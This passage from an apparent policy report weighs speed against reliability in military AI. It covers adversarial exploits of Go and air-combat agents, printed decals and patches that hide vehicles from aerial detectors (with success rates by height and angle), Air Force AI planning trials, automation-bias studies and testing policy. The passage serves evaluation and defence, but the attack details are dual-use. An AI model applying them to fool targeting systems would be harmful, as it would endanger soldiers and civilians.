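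Air combat is closer to this report's subject, and AI has done well at it in simulators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) reports that an AI agent decisively beat a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course in simulated dogfights, in trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In at least eight of the 22 studies the survey compares, researchers trained agents partly by self-play, as KataGo's developer did.

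This does not prove that the agents share KataGo's kind of weakness. The survey describes no experiment in which researchers trained an attacker to exploit a finished air-combat agent. Until someone tries this, we can infer little from an agent's high win rate against ordinary opponents about how it would do against an enemy who had studied it.

*Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) trained an agent against an opponent that followed hand-written rules. One rule made the opponent maintain its altitude, presumably to keep it from flying into the ground. The paper claims that the agent learned to defeat the opponent by exploiting this rule.

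The same agent then faced eight versions of the opponent, each with a different combination of rules. It outperformed all of them, but its performance fell sharply in some conditions. Li, Liu and Gao (2026) also list poor generalisation among the weaknesses of existing methods for training teams of combat aircraft.

The simulated fights are also simpler than real ones. Pierron and Lahire report that many studies use identical aircraft on both sides, and that several let the agent see everything, including opponents its radar would have missed. Militaries keep the performance of their radars secret, so outside researchers cannot fully correct this.

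### Fooling image recognition from the air

Adversarial inputs can fool a drone that recognises targets by camera. These are images or signals that someone has deliberately altered so that an AI system misreads them, such as a printed pattern that makes a vision model overlook a vehicle. The recent published measurements use civilian vehicles, so they are only indirect evidence about tanks or launchers.

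Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a printed decal on a vehicle seen from almost directly above. Against one model that outlines vehicles pixel by pixel, the attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time from heights of 19 to 30 metres. The success rate fell to 18 per cent from 30 to 40 metres and 4 per cent above 50 metres, because the camera could no longer pick up the pattern's detail. The decal never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees from vertical.

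Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them. None of the 21 trials at simulated heights within the tested range succeeded. These trials used an AI model that draws a box around each vehicle, while the 69 per cent success rate in the laboratory was against a different kind of model, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much less effective the decal is in the real world. Even in simulation, the decal hardly worked against the box-drawing kind, doing only slightly better than an ordinary marking of the same size. Twenty-one failures are also compatible with a true success rate of up to 13 per cent, and the researchers warn against treating the trials as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

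Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, did use real cars outdoors. On screen, their best patterns lay on the ground around the car and cut the model's confidence that it was seeing a car by 85.5 per cent on average. When they printed these patterns and filmed them from about 40 metres up, the model kept 43 to 75 per cent of its confidence. (The indoor and outdoor figures are averages of slightly different kinds.)

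A pattern on the car's roof did much better, losing almost none of its effect on the same street. On screen it had cut the model's confidence by 73 per cent, leaving 27 per cent, and on the street the model kept 20 to 34 per cent. In a car park filmed from 60 metres, results ranged from 21 to 75 per cent. An attacker who relied on the screen results would have chosen the wrong placement, but one outdoor test would have revealed the mistake.

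Woo and Lee attacked an old model and had full access to it, which an enemy might not have. Earlier outdoor results are mixed. Shrestha and colleagues cite Hartnett and others, who found printed attacks on overhead detectors substantially harder than previous research had suggested. They also cite Du and others, who found that such attacks do carry over to real cars.

The drones now flying in Ukraine get some protection from the angle and distance at which they see their targets. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away at a height of 100 metres sees its target from about 84 degrees off vertical, an angle at which Shrestha's roof decal had no effect. Once within 30 metres, the drone would have about a second left to fly. But a sharper camera would pick up a pattern's detail from further away, and somebody could design a pattern for the side of a vehicle.

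Both studies measured how well a pattern hides a vehicle, which would cause an autonomous weapon to overlook a real target. They do not show how easily an enemy could make a bus look like a missile launcher, which would cause the weapon to attack the wrong target. That matters more to an army worried about hitting civilians or its own side.

### From Go to war

The Go attackers could play as often as they liked against an exact copy of their opponent, and losing a game used only some computing time. No enemy in war will fully share this advantage. An air force that wants to learn how a new missile battery behaves may see it fire only a few dozen times and lose aircraft while watching. It also cannot be sure why an attack failed.

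Simulators can supply much of the missing practice. *BVR Sim* (Sun, 2026) describes an open air-combat simulator that runs one-on-one fights 104 times faster than real time. At that speed, one copy could run about 30,000 five-minute fights a day. But this practice is useful only if the simulated opponent behaves like the real one.

An enemy can get a realistic opponent to practise against by capturing one, as Israel did with the MiG transponders used to develop Combat Tree. Drones are captured far more often than jets were. Wang and colleagues needed only to give KataGo positions and see its replies, so encrypting a weapon's software may not be enough if the captured weapon still runs. An enemy without a copy could try to build an imitation from observed behaviour. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) trains an attacker this way, though it still uses many games against the victim. Retraining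 the victim against that attacker made it substantially more resistant to other attackers, so the method can also help defenders.

Attacks that work on more than one system might reduce the need for a copy of the target, but the Go results suggest that people have to help adapt them. A program that reused its winning moves against a different opponent won about one game in 20, while a person who understood why the moves worked won nine in ten against a bot he had not trained on. Learning that an enemy's drones all misjudge a certain kind of scene may therefore be more useful than having a computer-generated pattern that fools one model.

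The defender can also change the software. A fixed attack was easy to stop in every Go experiment, so an army that collects failures and updates its weapons quickly could make each trick short-lived. Quick updates improve reliability and don't depend on how fast a weapon fires. An enemy who has to capture the new version before attacking it again may fall behind. The defender also has an exact copy of the weapon from the start and knows how well its sensors really perform, so it can test attacks on the weapon before the enemy does. It loses that head start if it fields the weapon before spending time trying to break it.

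Hidden information could help either side. Both Go players see the whole board, so the attacker can always see whether the ring is complete. In war, an attacker may not know which of his aircraft the enemy's radar has detected, and an elaborate trap that depends on knowing this could easily fail. Hidden information makes the method harder to use but doesn't rule it out. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) develops adversarial policies for games in which each player sees only part of the situation.

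On the other hand, an enemy in war has more options than a Go attacker, who can only place a stone or pass. The enemy can jam a radar, copy a friendly signal or disguise a truck, and each of these adds ways to create a situation that a weapon misjudges. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because its narrow set of legal moves should make it one of the easiest settings in which to build a robust AI.

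Go programs may be unusually easy to exploit, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They point to training methods that researchers have used for poker and for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. These methods aim for a strategy that no opponent can exploit, instead of one that beats copies of itself. *SUB-PLAY* notes that such a strategy is, in general, very hard to compute exactly. A method that works for Stratego also may not work for a battlefield, whose rules nobody can write down.

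The other difference is that KataGo played without human supervision. Even a novice who knew what to look for could have spotted the ring and stopped the program from losing. This is a strong argument for keeping a person in charge of a machine, even one that is better than they are at nearly everything, if they have minutes to decide, as the Vincennes crew did. The argument is weak when a supersonic missile leaves them six seconds.

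## Trials that measured both the speed and the errors of military decision aids

Staff officers who work with AI planning tools have to spot the machine's mistakes in time. Since 2025 the US Air Force has run trials in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which officers and software plan the same kinds of operation. It has published some figures on how long each took and how many of the plans were usable. The software only proposes plans, so the results apply more to a headquarters, where officers have minutes or hours, than to a missile battery.

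### Ten plans in eight seconds

In the first round, in April 2025, American and Canadian staff worked through one combat scenario in the usual way and then a similar one with AI tools. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's finding that the staff decided seven times faster with the tools and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the trial, called the tools' errors "on par with human error". The staff used the tools second, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

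The second round, held that summer, focused on choosing the best available weapon for each target. Six companies and one military team had two weeks to build the software. In September Major General Robert Claude told reporters that officers had produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software had produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the software's speed as 400 times that of the officers, measured in plans per second. An officer waiting for the first batch of plans would get it in 1/120 of the time.

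Claude added that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example, a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Such a plan looks complete, and only someone who knows both the weapon and the forecast would notice the problem.

The U.S. Department of War gave a more favourable official account of the same round in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), which rated the software as accurate as people. In one case, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

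That is one solution every 0.6 seconds, far more than any staff could check. Checking also removes much of the software's speed advantage. Suppose three plans in ten are flawed and an officer needs a minute to examine each one. If he catches every flaw, he will find a sound plan in about a minute and a half on average. That is still about ten times faster than 16 minutes, but not 120 times faster. If he misses half the flaws, about 18 per cent of the plans he approves will be bad.

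Giving the software smaller tasks is one way to help him. Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people can still sense what the right answer should look like if the task is narrow enough.

### 97 per cent against 48

The software did best in the third round, in September 2025, when American, Canadian and British personnel had to plan operations that combined aircraft with ships, satellites or electronic warfare. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

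Within four months, a general had said that not all of the fast plans were usable, and the Air Force had reported that the machine's plans were twice as likely to be usable as the officers' own. Both statements can be true. General Claude was talking about the second round, which had a different task and earlier versions of the tools. He did not say how many plans failed or that the officers' plans were better. If the officers also did badly in that round, the software could have made many mistakes and still matched them.

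In the third round, the best tool was both faster and more accurate than the humans, which counts against the assumption that speed must reduce accuracy. The size of its lead is hard to judge because the Air Force compared the best of up to seven tools with a typical human performance, and did not publish the other tools' scores or the number of plans it judged.

Colonel John Ohlund, who by then led the trials, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of instructions and weapons data beforehand, and people under pressure forgot or misremembered them. "The computer does not forget,"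 Ohlund said. The software's advantage seems fair, because a real war would also bring unfamiliar problems and too much to read.

Another of his caveats weakens the result more. The company behind the 97 per cent tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written instructions into a form its software could use. If someone has to do this before each operation, the tool's measured time should include it, but the Air Force hasn't said how long it took.

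The simulation in the third round also could not fully include weather, although Claude's example of a bad plan in the second round involved cloud. Organisers announced some weather effects by hand, such as a closed airfield. Henley does not mention any check of whether the software still chose infrared weapons on cloudy days, so the 97 per cent may partly reflect an easier test.

Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for use. A participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on.

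### Joining the tools together

The Air Force describes 13 steps for reaching an executable plan, and generating a plan is only one of them. In May 2026 it tried linking three tools from different companies. The first identified what could be done about a target, the second chose the weapon and the third planned the operation. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes an officer whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task the week before and could now do five or six, though the team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way and the early trends resembled the previous results.

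Linked tools can pass mistakes on. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right 91 per cent of the time. With 13 tools, the figure drops to 67 per cent. If each is right only 70 per cent of the time, three tools will all be right about a third of the time. These figures are only a rough warning, because a later tool or a person may catch an earlier mistake, but they show why the accuracy of the whole chain needs to be measured separately. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that the volume and quality of plans increased in the second week, but gives no error rate.

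*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Air Force announced its latest round in September 2026. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) describes a useful design, in which software scored runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, and the rules of engagement changed partway through. But the Air Force has again released no figures on speed or accuracy.

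None of the published accounts mentions an opponent who was trying to fool the software. The Go experiments suggest that such an opponent matters a great deal, since KataGo also had an excellent record until somebody trained against it. The accounts also don't describe how much harm the failed plans would have done. A plan that would waste fuel and a plan that would bomb the wrong building each count as one invalid plan, although a commander would accept many of the first kind to avoid one of the second.

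The organisations that run the trials also have a stake in the results. Cannon's team created the framework the tools are built on. In the latest round, the Air Force Research Laboratory helped lead the event, wrote the scoring software, and built the system that connected the tools. Claude and Ohlund were frank about the weaknesses, but outsiders cannot check the scores without the plans and the marking scheme.

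### Nine thousand people and an aircraft on a screen

This leaves open how well people check a machine's answer in a hurry. They may trust the machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias, or reject its advice too readily, which they call algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received an opinion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the opinion right or wrong at random.

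People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points.

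The harder rounds raised it by about 3.5 points, but this doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure, because difficulty combined the time limit with how much of the aircraft was hidden, and the harder rounds always came last.

In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, people correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. People that unsure have good reason to accept advice, so changing an answer doesn't necessarily mean they trusted the machine too much. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who listens to AI than about how often it misleads competent operators.

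### The West Point cadets

A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), used people who could do the task. It compared 236 West Point cadets, tested in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could check the answer against a guide.

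| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Gave up a right answer for wrong advice (estimate) | about 35% | about 11% |

The third row adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and views of AI. The last row is a rough estimate of the share of correct answers that people abandoned because of wrong advice. It divides the third row by the first, since wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right, and it assumes that people did as well in these rounds as in practice. By this estimate, wrong advice led the cadets to abandon about one correct answer in nine. They did much better than the public, but that is still a lot of errors if the aircraft is friendly.

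Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure is probably misleading. The advice was correct in only about half the rounds, so people would have had to reject about nine out of ten correct suggestions. Cadets who were right 77 per cent of the time in practice can't have disagreed with correct advice that often. The count seems to include everyone who kept their answer, even when the advice confirmed it.

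The researchers think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but they did not test this. The cadets were volunteers who answered three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. Training can also have the opposite effect, as it did with the Patriot crews the Army taught to trust their system.

### Time pressure on its own

The best recent test of time pressure comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. Each time, they did half the images under time pressure. AI advice improved their results overall and offset some of the harm from hurrying. But in about 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate.

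These errors were larger under time pressure, because hurried experts moved their estimates closer to the machine's, but they were no more frequent. A missile crew either fires or does not, so the frequency is the more relevant result for it. With only 28 experts, though, the study could have missed a modest increase in frequency. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with conflicting results. Time pressure made people rely on automation more in one and less in another.

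*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 medical providers on decisions about patients with traumatic injuries, a task closer to combat in its urgency. The providers were more likely to decide correctly when an AI system gave them both information and a recommendation than when they had no AI support. But the study also found a trade-off between accuracy and time in giving recommendations.

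Trained people doing their own job may resist bad advice better than the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine did too, and they found much weaker evidence of bias than the other six. The survey suggests that many participants in those six, such as people paid small amounts for online tasks, had little reason to check the answers.

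### When the machine is nearly always right

An air defence crew have a much stronger reason to check a decision aid's advice than the cadets had, but they may also be afraid. The cadets were working for a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course marks. The Air Force put people under stress in Las Vegas, but none of them thought a missile was coming. Fear might lead an operator to accept a warning because ignoring it could kill him, or to refuse to depend on a machine at all. The War Zone mentions a fighter pilot in an earlier Pentagon test who switched off his AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

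The experiments probably also make people look more careful than they would be in real service. The advice in the aircraft task was wrong half the time, and no military would field a system that unreliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer using a planning tool that is right 97 per cent of the time would see about 32 good plans for every bad one, and may have stopped checking closely by the time a bad one appears. The Air Force could measure this by slipping known bad plans into a long run of good ones and counting how many its officers approve, but it has not published such a test.

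## Whether more reliable AI will remove the trade-off

A planning tool that gets one plan in 33 wrong today may get only one in 1,000 wrong in a few years, and it would then matter much less if officers had stopped checking the plans. Weapons may improve in the same way. If so, the trade-off between speed and reliability is temporary, and cautious armies are giving up speed to avoid mistakes that their machines will soon stop making.

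### The case that the problem will go away

The strongest evidence for this view comes from the third round of the Air Force's planning trials, in which the best tool was both faster and more accurate than people. Better sensors can also improve speed and accuracy, since a radar that detects a missile from further away gives the crew more time and more readings. Faster computing could help even more. The most careful of the sequential firing rules described earlier takes about 12 seconds to identify a real enemy if each look takes two seconds, which is too slow against a supersonic sea-skimming missile. It would take about 0.6 seconds if each look took a tenth of a second.

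People are unlikely to improve nearly this fast, and they get tired and bored. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than the operator who approves its shots, and the operator can't tell which of its decisions are wrong, human approval mostly adds delay.

This is a good argument against making a person approve every shot, but it doesn't follow that the machine should fire at once. The same machine might make even fewer mistakes if it took two more seconds, and somebody has to decide whether the gain in accuracy is worth the delay.

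### More time still helps a better machine

Language models can resist attacks better when they have more time to reason. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The more computing the models used for reasoning, the less often the attacks succeeded, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. The researchers had not trained the models to resist these attacks, so the improvement came from the extra reasoning. In some important cases, however, more reasoning did not help.

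Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, later found a similar benefit in smaller models that anyone can download. But when they let the attacker see the model's intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the model easier to attack. They warn that hiding the reasoning may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes extract it. An enemy who captures a working drone might be able to do the same.

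*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computing helps most when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, so the extra computing adds more protection to models that are already robust. When the researchers weakened their attacks, which made the inputs more familiar, less robust models began to benefit too. Similarly, extra search did little for the Go program KataGo until its developer trained it against the ring trick.

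If weapons behave like this, better technology has two opposite effects on the value of waiting. A more robust weapon has fewer errors left to remove, but each extra second may remove a larger share of them. None of these studies tested a weapon, and more computing doesn't always take more time, because extra chips can sometimes do the same work sooner.

Faster chips can't shorten every wait, though. The RAF board thought Patriot would have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed, but even a faster computer couldn't have detected that change until the pilot turned.

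### Average success and repeated success

Two autonomous weapons can have the same average success rate but differ in how consistently they succeed at a given task. Suppose one AI agent succeeds nine times in ten at every task, while another always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth. Both average 90 per cent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a measure called pass^k to evaluate agents that operate computers. It estimates how likely an agent is to succeed at a task in all of k attempts, averaged over all tasks. For eight attempts, the first agent scores 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, and the second scores 90 per cent.

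An office would probably prefer the second agent, because its users would soon learn which task not to give it. An army might prefer the first, because an enemy who discovers the tenth task can present it every time but can't choose when a random failure will happen. If there is time, the first agent can also improve its results by trying several times and taking the majority answer. This doesn't help the second agent, which fails in the same way on every attempt. So consistency is useful to measure, but an agent with a high score can still have the kind of fault that opponents used to beat KataGo. The Air Force's figure of 97 per cent doesn't show whether the best tool's failures were scattered or came from one kind of problem.

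The same paper investigates three possible causes of inconsistency: randomness in the model and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the plan the agent chooses. According to Hawley, an ambiguous order also contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computing and money each time. For a weapon, variation in computing could mean variation in speed. A system that decides in three seconds on average but occasionally takes ten will sometimes respond too late to a threat that leaves it six seconds, even if its decisions are always right.

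Other industries have begun to turn these ideas into rules for testing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, with more of them when results vary more or mistakes are more serious. It reports each measure separately instead of combining them into one score, and it has testers set the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin so that no one can choose a pass mark that the system happens to meet.

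### Proving that a failure is rare

Suppose a weapon goes through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a weapon completes 300 trials without failing, its failure rate is probably below one in 100. Showing that the rate is probably below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. If the weapon fails once during testing, the testers need about 4.7 million trials to support that last claim.

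A standard of one error in a million opportunities is not necessarily excessive. Patriot roughly met it in 2003, by the Defense Science Board's estimate of how many opportunities it had to err, but still lost its authority to fire.

The test also rejects many good weapons. A weapon that fails on average once in a million trials has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through three million without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often still has only a 74 per cent chance. A manufacturer therefore has to build something far better than the requirement or pay for a longer test that allows a few failures.

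Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. A hundred copies of the open air-combat simulator described earlier could run three million five-minute fights in a day, but the results would apply only to the simulator's version of radar, weather and enemy behaviour. The trials also have to be independent. Running 300 situations 10,000 times each gives three million trials, but if a weapon always fails in certain situations, this amounts to only 300 tests. Even with no failures, testers could conclude only that the weapon fails in fewer than about 1 per cent of situations.

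A software update can make earlier trials irrelevant, especially if it retrains a neural network, because training on new examples can change how the network handles old ones. If a weapon depended on a new commercial model, testers working to the 30-day target in Hegseth's AI strategy would need to run 1,000 trials a day without a failure just to show that the weapon failed less than once in 10,000 times.

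Engineers can reduce how much they have to prove about a neural network by adding simple rules that it can't override. For example, they could stop a ship's gun from firing at anything above 50 metres, and check that rule by reading the code instead of running millions of trials. The network could not override the limit however badly it misread an aircraft, though engineers would still have to test how accurately the radar measures height.

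### An enemy who responds to the improvement

The formula also depends on the weapon meeting the same mix of situations in war as in testing, and an intelligent enemy will try to prevent that. The attackers in Go beat every defended program once they could train against it.

Giving the weapon more time makes such an attack harder, but perhaps not hard enough. When Tseng and colleagues let one defended Go program search four times as many positions, a new attacker needed slightly more than four times as much training to beat it. The program has to do the extra search on every move, while the attacker only has to train once.

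The enemy can also reduce the time defenders have to respond. If better software lets defenders identify a drone reliably in ten seconds, the enemy can build a faster drone or launch it from closer, leaving the defenders only five. They are still better off than with the old software, but they again have to choose between a fast identification and a reliable one.

Senator Gallego described another incentive in his letter to Hegseth. Friendly fire by an autonomous weapon could lead an ally to restrict American access to its bases or airspace, which he argued makes an adversary more likely to manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause such an incident. An enemy who wants a base closed needs to cause only one serious mistake at the right moment, without having to defeat the weapon in general.

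### When waiting stops being worthwhile

The trade-off stops mattering once the errors that more time would prevent do less harm than the delay. Suppose that each extra second halves the chance of an error, and that an error does as much harm as 100 seconds of delay. If the weapon starts with a 20 per cent chance of an error, the first extra second cuts that chance to 10 per cent, which prevents as much harm, on average, as ten seconds of delay would cause. The fourth extra second prevents the equivalent of 1.25 seconds of delay and the fifth only about 0.6, so the weapon should wait four seconds.

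| Chance of error if it fires at once | Best wait if an error is as bad as 100 seconds of delay | Best wait if an error is as bad as 10,000 seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 5% | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 1% | None | 6 seconds |
| 0.1% | None | 3 seconds |
| 0.01% | None | None |

When errors do fairly little harm, the weapon should fire at once if it is wrong less than about one time in 50. When errors are a hundred times worse, it should fire at once only if it is wrong less than about one time in 5,000. Even then, the best wait is never more than ten seconds, and a crew with several minutes can easily wait that long. Speed and reliability seriously conflict only when errors do great harm and the crew has seconds to act.

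The numbers are invented, and the halving is optimistic. If the weapon's later looks share a fault with its first, waiting removes few errors, so the calculation favours deciding immediately. But that decision may be just as unreliable as before, and the firing threshold may then require the weapon to hold its fire.

Chaff is probably the clearest case where speed should already take priority over reliability, since launching it in a false alarm usually does little harm. The case is almost as clear for cheap interceptor drones where no crewed aircraft are flying, because a mistake wastes about $3,000. Speed should also take priority in terminal guidance if a person has chosen the target and the drone would otherwise be lost to jamming. Ballistic missile defence comes close to being such a case. An error can do great harm, but so can each second of delay, and few friendly objects fly like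 a ballistic missile. The false tracks of 2003 show that it still needs a check against another sensor.

Weapons that search for enemy radars are somewhere in the middle. Just Security describes Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and attack radars by itself from the early 1990s. Few civilian objects transmit like a missile battery, but friendly batteries do, and in 2003 an F-16 pilot hit a friendly Patriot radar by mistake.

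Identifying aircraft where airliners are flying is the furthest from this point, because a mistake can kill hundreds of people and a delay often does little harm. Searching for vehicles on land is another difficult case. In a scenario from Just Security, a swarm of drones is sent to attack a tank formation that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the swarm would have to search for them one by one. It may come across trucks, buses and friendly vehicles that were nowhere near the original formation. A tank that escapes can do harm later, but seldom within seconds.

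### How the Pentagon decides what is reliable enough

American policy gives no number for any of these tasks. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. It also requires the standard of proof to match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. This is sensible, because a weapon that might hit a decoy needs less proof than one that might hit an airliner. But the directive does not specify how many trials would be enough, and although it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum reliability thresholds, it sets none itself.

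The directive also requires both quick changes and careful retesting. Before fielding, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. After fielding, testers must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features, and they may have to retest the whole system after some changes. A large enough change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures requires a new senior review.

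The supervised base and ship defences that are exempt from this review must still be tested. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. Those weapons must still be tested, but without the review, the officials who would have checked the results no longer do so.

The Pentagon's independent test office judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standard. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit published that December, compared the Pentagon with leading companies, which test a product repeatedly as they develop it. It concluded that the Pentagon could instead buy weapons faster, and improve testing, by adopting more of these companies' practices, and it made 13 recommendations.

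Congress has added some oversight. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive, and to explain why. The act also orders a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and assessments of the department's major AI systems by January 2028. It sets no performance thresholds, which Basumallik and colleagues consider understandable because numbers in a law could quickly become outdated. They are more concerned that the act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, which could exclude an AI system in a weapon that 200 people operate.

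The White House order of June 2026 at least separates reliability from robustness, which can be confused in a single test score. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended ones. A brittle weapon could pass a reliability test and fail a robustness test. The order gave officials until 3 September to update the directive, which they must then review every year, and until 3 October to submit standard test methods. It is unclear whether they met either deadline.

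Written standards matter only if programmes follow them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes another congressional audit, from October 2026, in which officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow its guidelines. The auditors surveyed projects that included weapons for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

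In November, Hegseth issued a memo meant to reform the long approval process for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster approval makes sense for a cheap interceptor that defends troops in an empty area, where the worst likely error is a wasted shot. The same interceptor at a base beside a civilian airport would need much stronger proof of reliability, even with identical software.
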